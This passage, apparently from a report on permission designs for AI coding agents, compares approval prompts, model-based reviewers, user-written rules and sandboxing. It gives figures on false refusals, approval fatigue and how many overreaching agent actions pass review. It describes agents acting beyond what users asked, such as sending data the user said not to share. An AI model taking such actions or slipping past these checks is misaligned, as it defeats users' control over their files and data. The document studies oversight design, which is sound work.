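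Someone also has to maintain the policy, and a list of forbidden commands can keep growing, as Roy's did. Many users avoid this work with very broad rules, which take seconds to write but give up most of the protection. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. It also reports that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow a whole programming language's interpreter, which can do much the same.

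False refusals depend heavily on a gate's settings, as the causal gating tests showed. Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a model that reviews calls in two stages. On 10,000 real calls by Anthropic's staff, the fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5%. The slower second stage reduced this to 0.4%, but the share of real overreaching actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. There were only 52 overreaching actions in the sample.

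A false refusal usually leads to one retry, because the agent receives the reason and can try something else. If false refusals were independent, a task with 50 reviewed calls would have about an 18% chance of at least one false refusal. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the host returns control to the user, or ends the run if no user is present.

### Approval fatigue

People who answer many approval prompts tend to stop reading them, which developers call approval fatigue. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of prompts, and by August 2026 the figure was 97%. Users do object to some of Claude's proposals, since they rejected 39% of the plans it presented, but the high acceptance rate for prompts could also mean that most commands are safe.

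Anthropic also tested attention directly. An outside vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Their review was a very weak check, although they had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was testing its own product.

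Vague approval prompts make this worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the actions were approved automatically, often because the user had switched prompts off. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do to the files.

More informative prompts help, but they take longer to read. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers judge an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the agent asks to send an approved auditor a file containing data the user had said not to share.

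| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The difference between the last two rows could be chance. Someone who answers 100 prompts a day would spend about 28 more minutes a day answering the last kind of prompt than the first, and the volunteers' reported workload also rose by more than half.

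Letting users write rules in advance did not solve the problem either. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways for people without a software background to supervise 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved each action, another had a model review the actions, and the third set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences, such as spending money.

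The rules reduced prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 per person, but total time, including setup, was not reliably lower. The third group also blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved each action. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through.

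Sandboxing lets an agent run commands without asking permission, as long as they stay within fixed limits on files and network access. In Anthropic's internal tests, this cut permission prompts by 84%. Omission can therefore reduce one of the main drawbacks of denial, the attention users spend answering prompts, provided the limits fit the work well enough that the agent rarely asks to go outside them.

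### Which costs have direct comparisons

The 84% figure comes closest to directly comparing how much attention the two designs require, but it counts only prompts. It leaves out the time users spend configuring the sandbox and any work the agent fails to finish. Yan's study and Anthropic's test with paid testers compare different ways of applying denial, and Boundary-Bench compares limits with no limits.

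The closest comparison of finished work is between TACIT and CaMeL, but both systems mix omission with denial, so their scores don't show the effect of either design alone. CaMeL's extra token use can't be attributed to one design for the same reason. Claude Code's documentation directly compares how removing a tool and blocking it affect caching, but gives no measured difference in cost.

None of these studies compares the hours needed to write narrow tools with those needed to maintain rules, though this labor may well be a small company's largest expense. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that researchers have no agreed criteria here, and recommends that they report false denials, user burden and delay alongside the attacks a system prevents.

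Boundary-Bench could support a fairer test, because its limits apply to the machine and leave the tasks unchanged. Researchers could run the same tasks twice, once with the limits listed in the prompt and once with a gate that refuses the same operations and gives a reason. Comparing the results would separate the effect of lacking a capability from the effect of discovering that it is missing.
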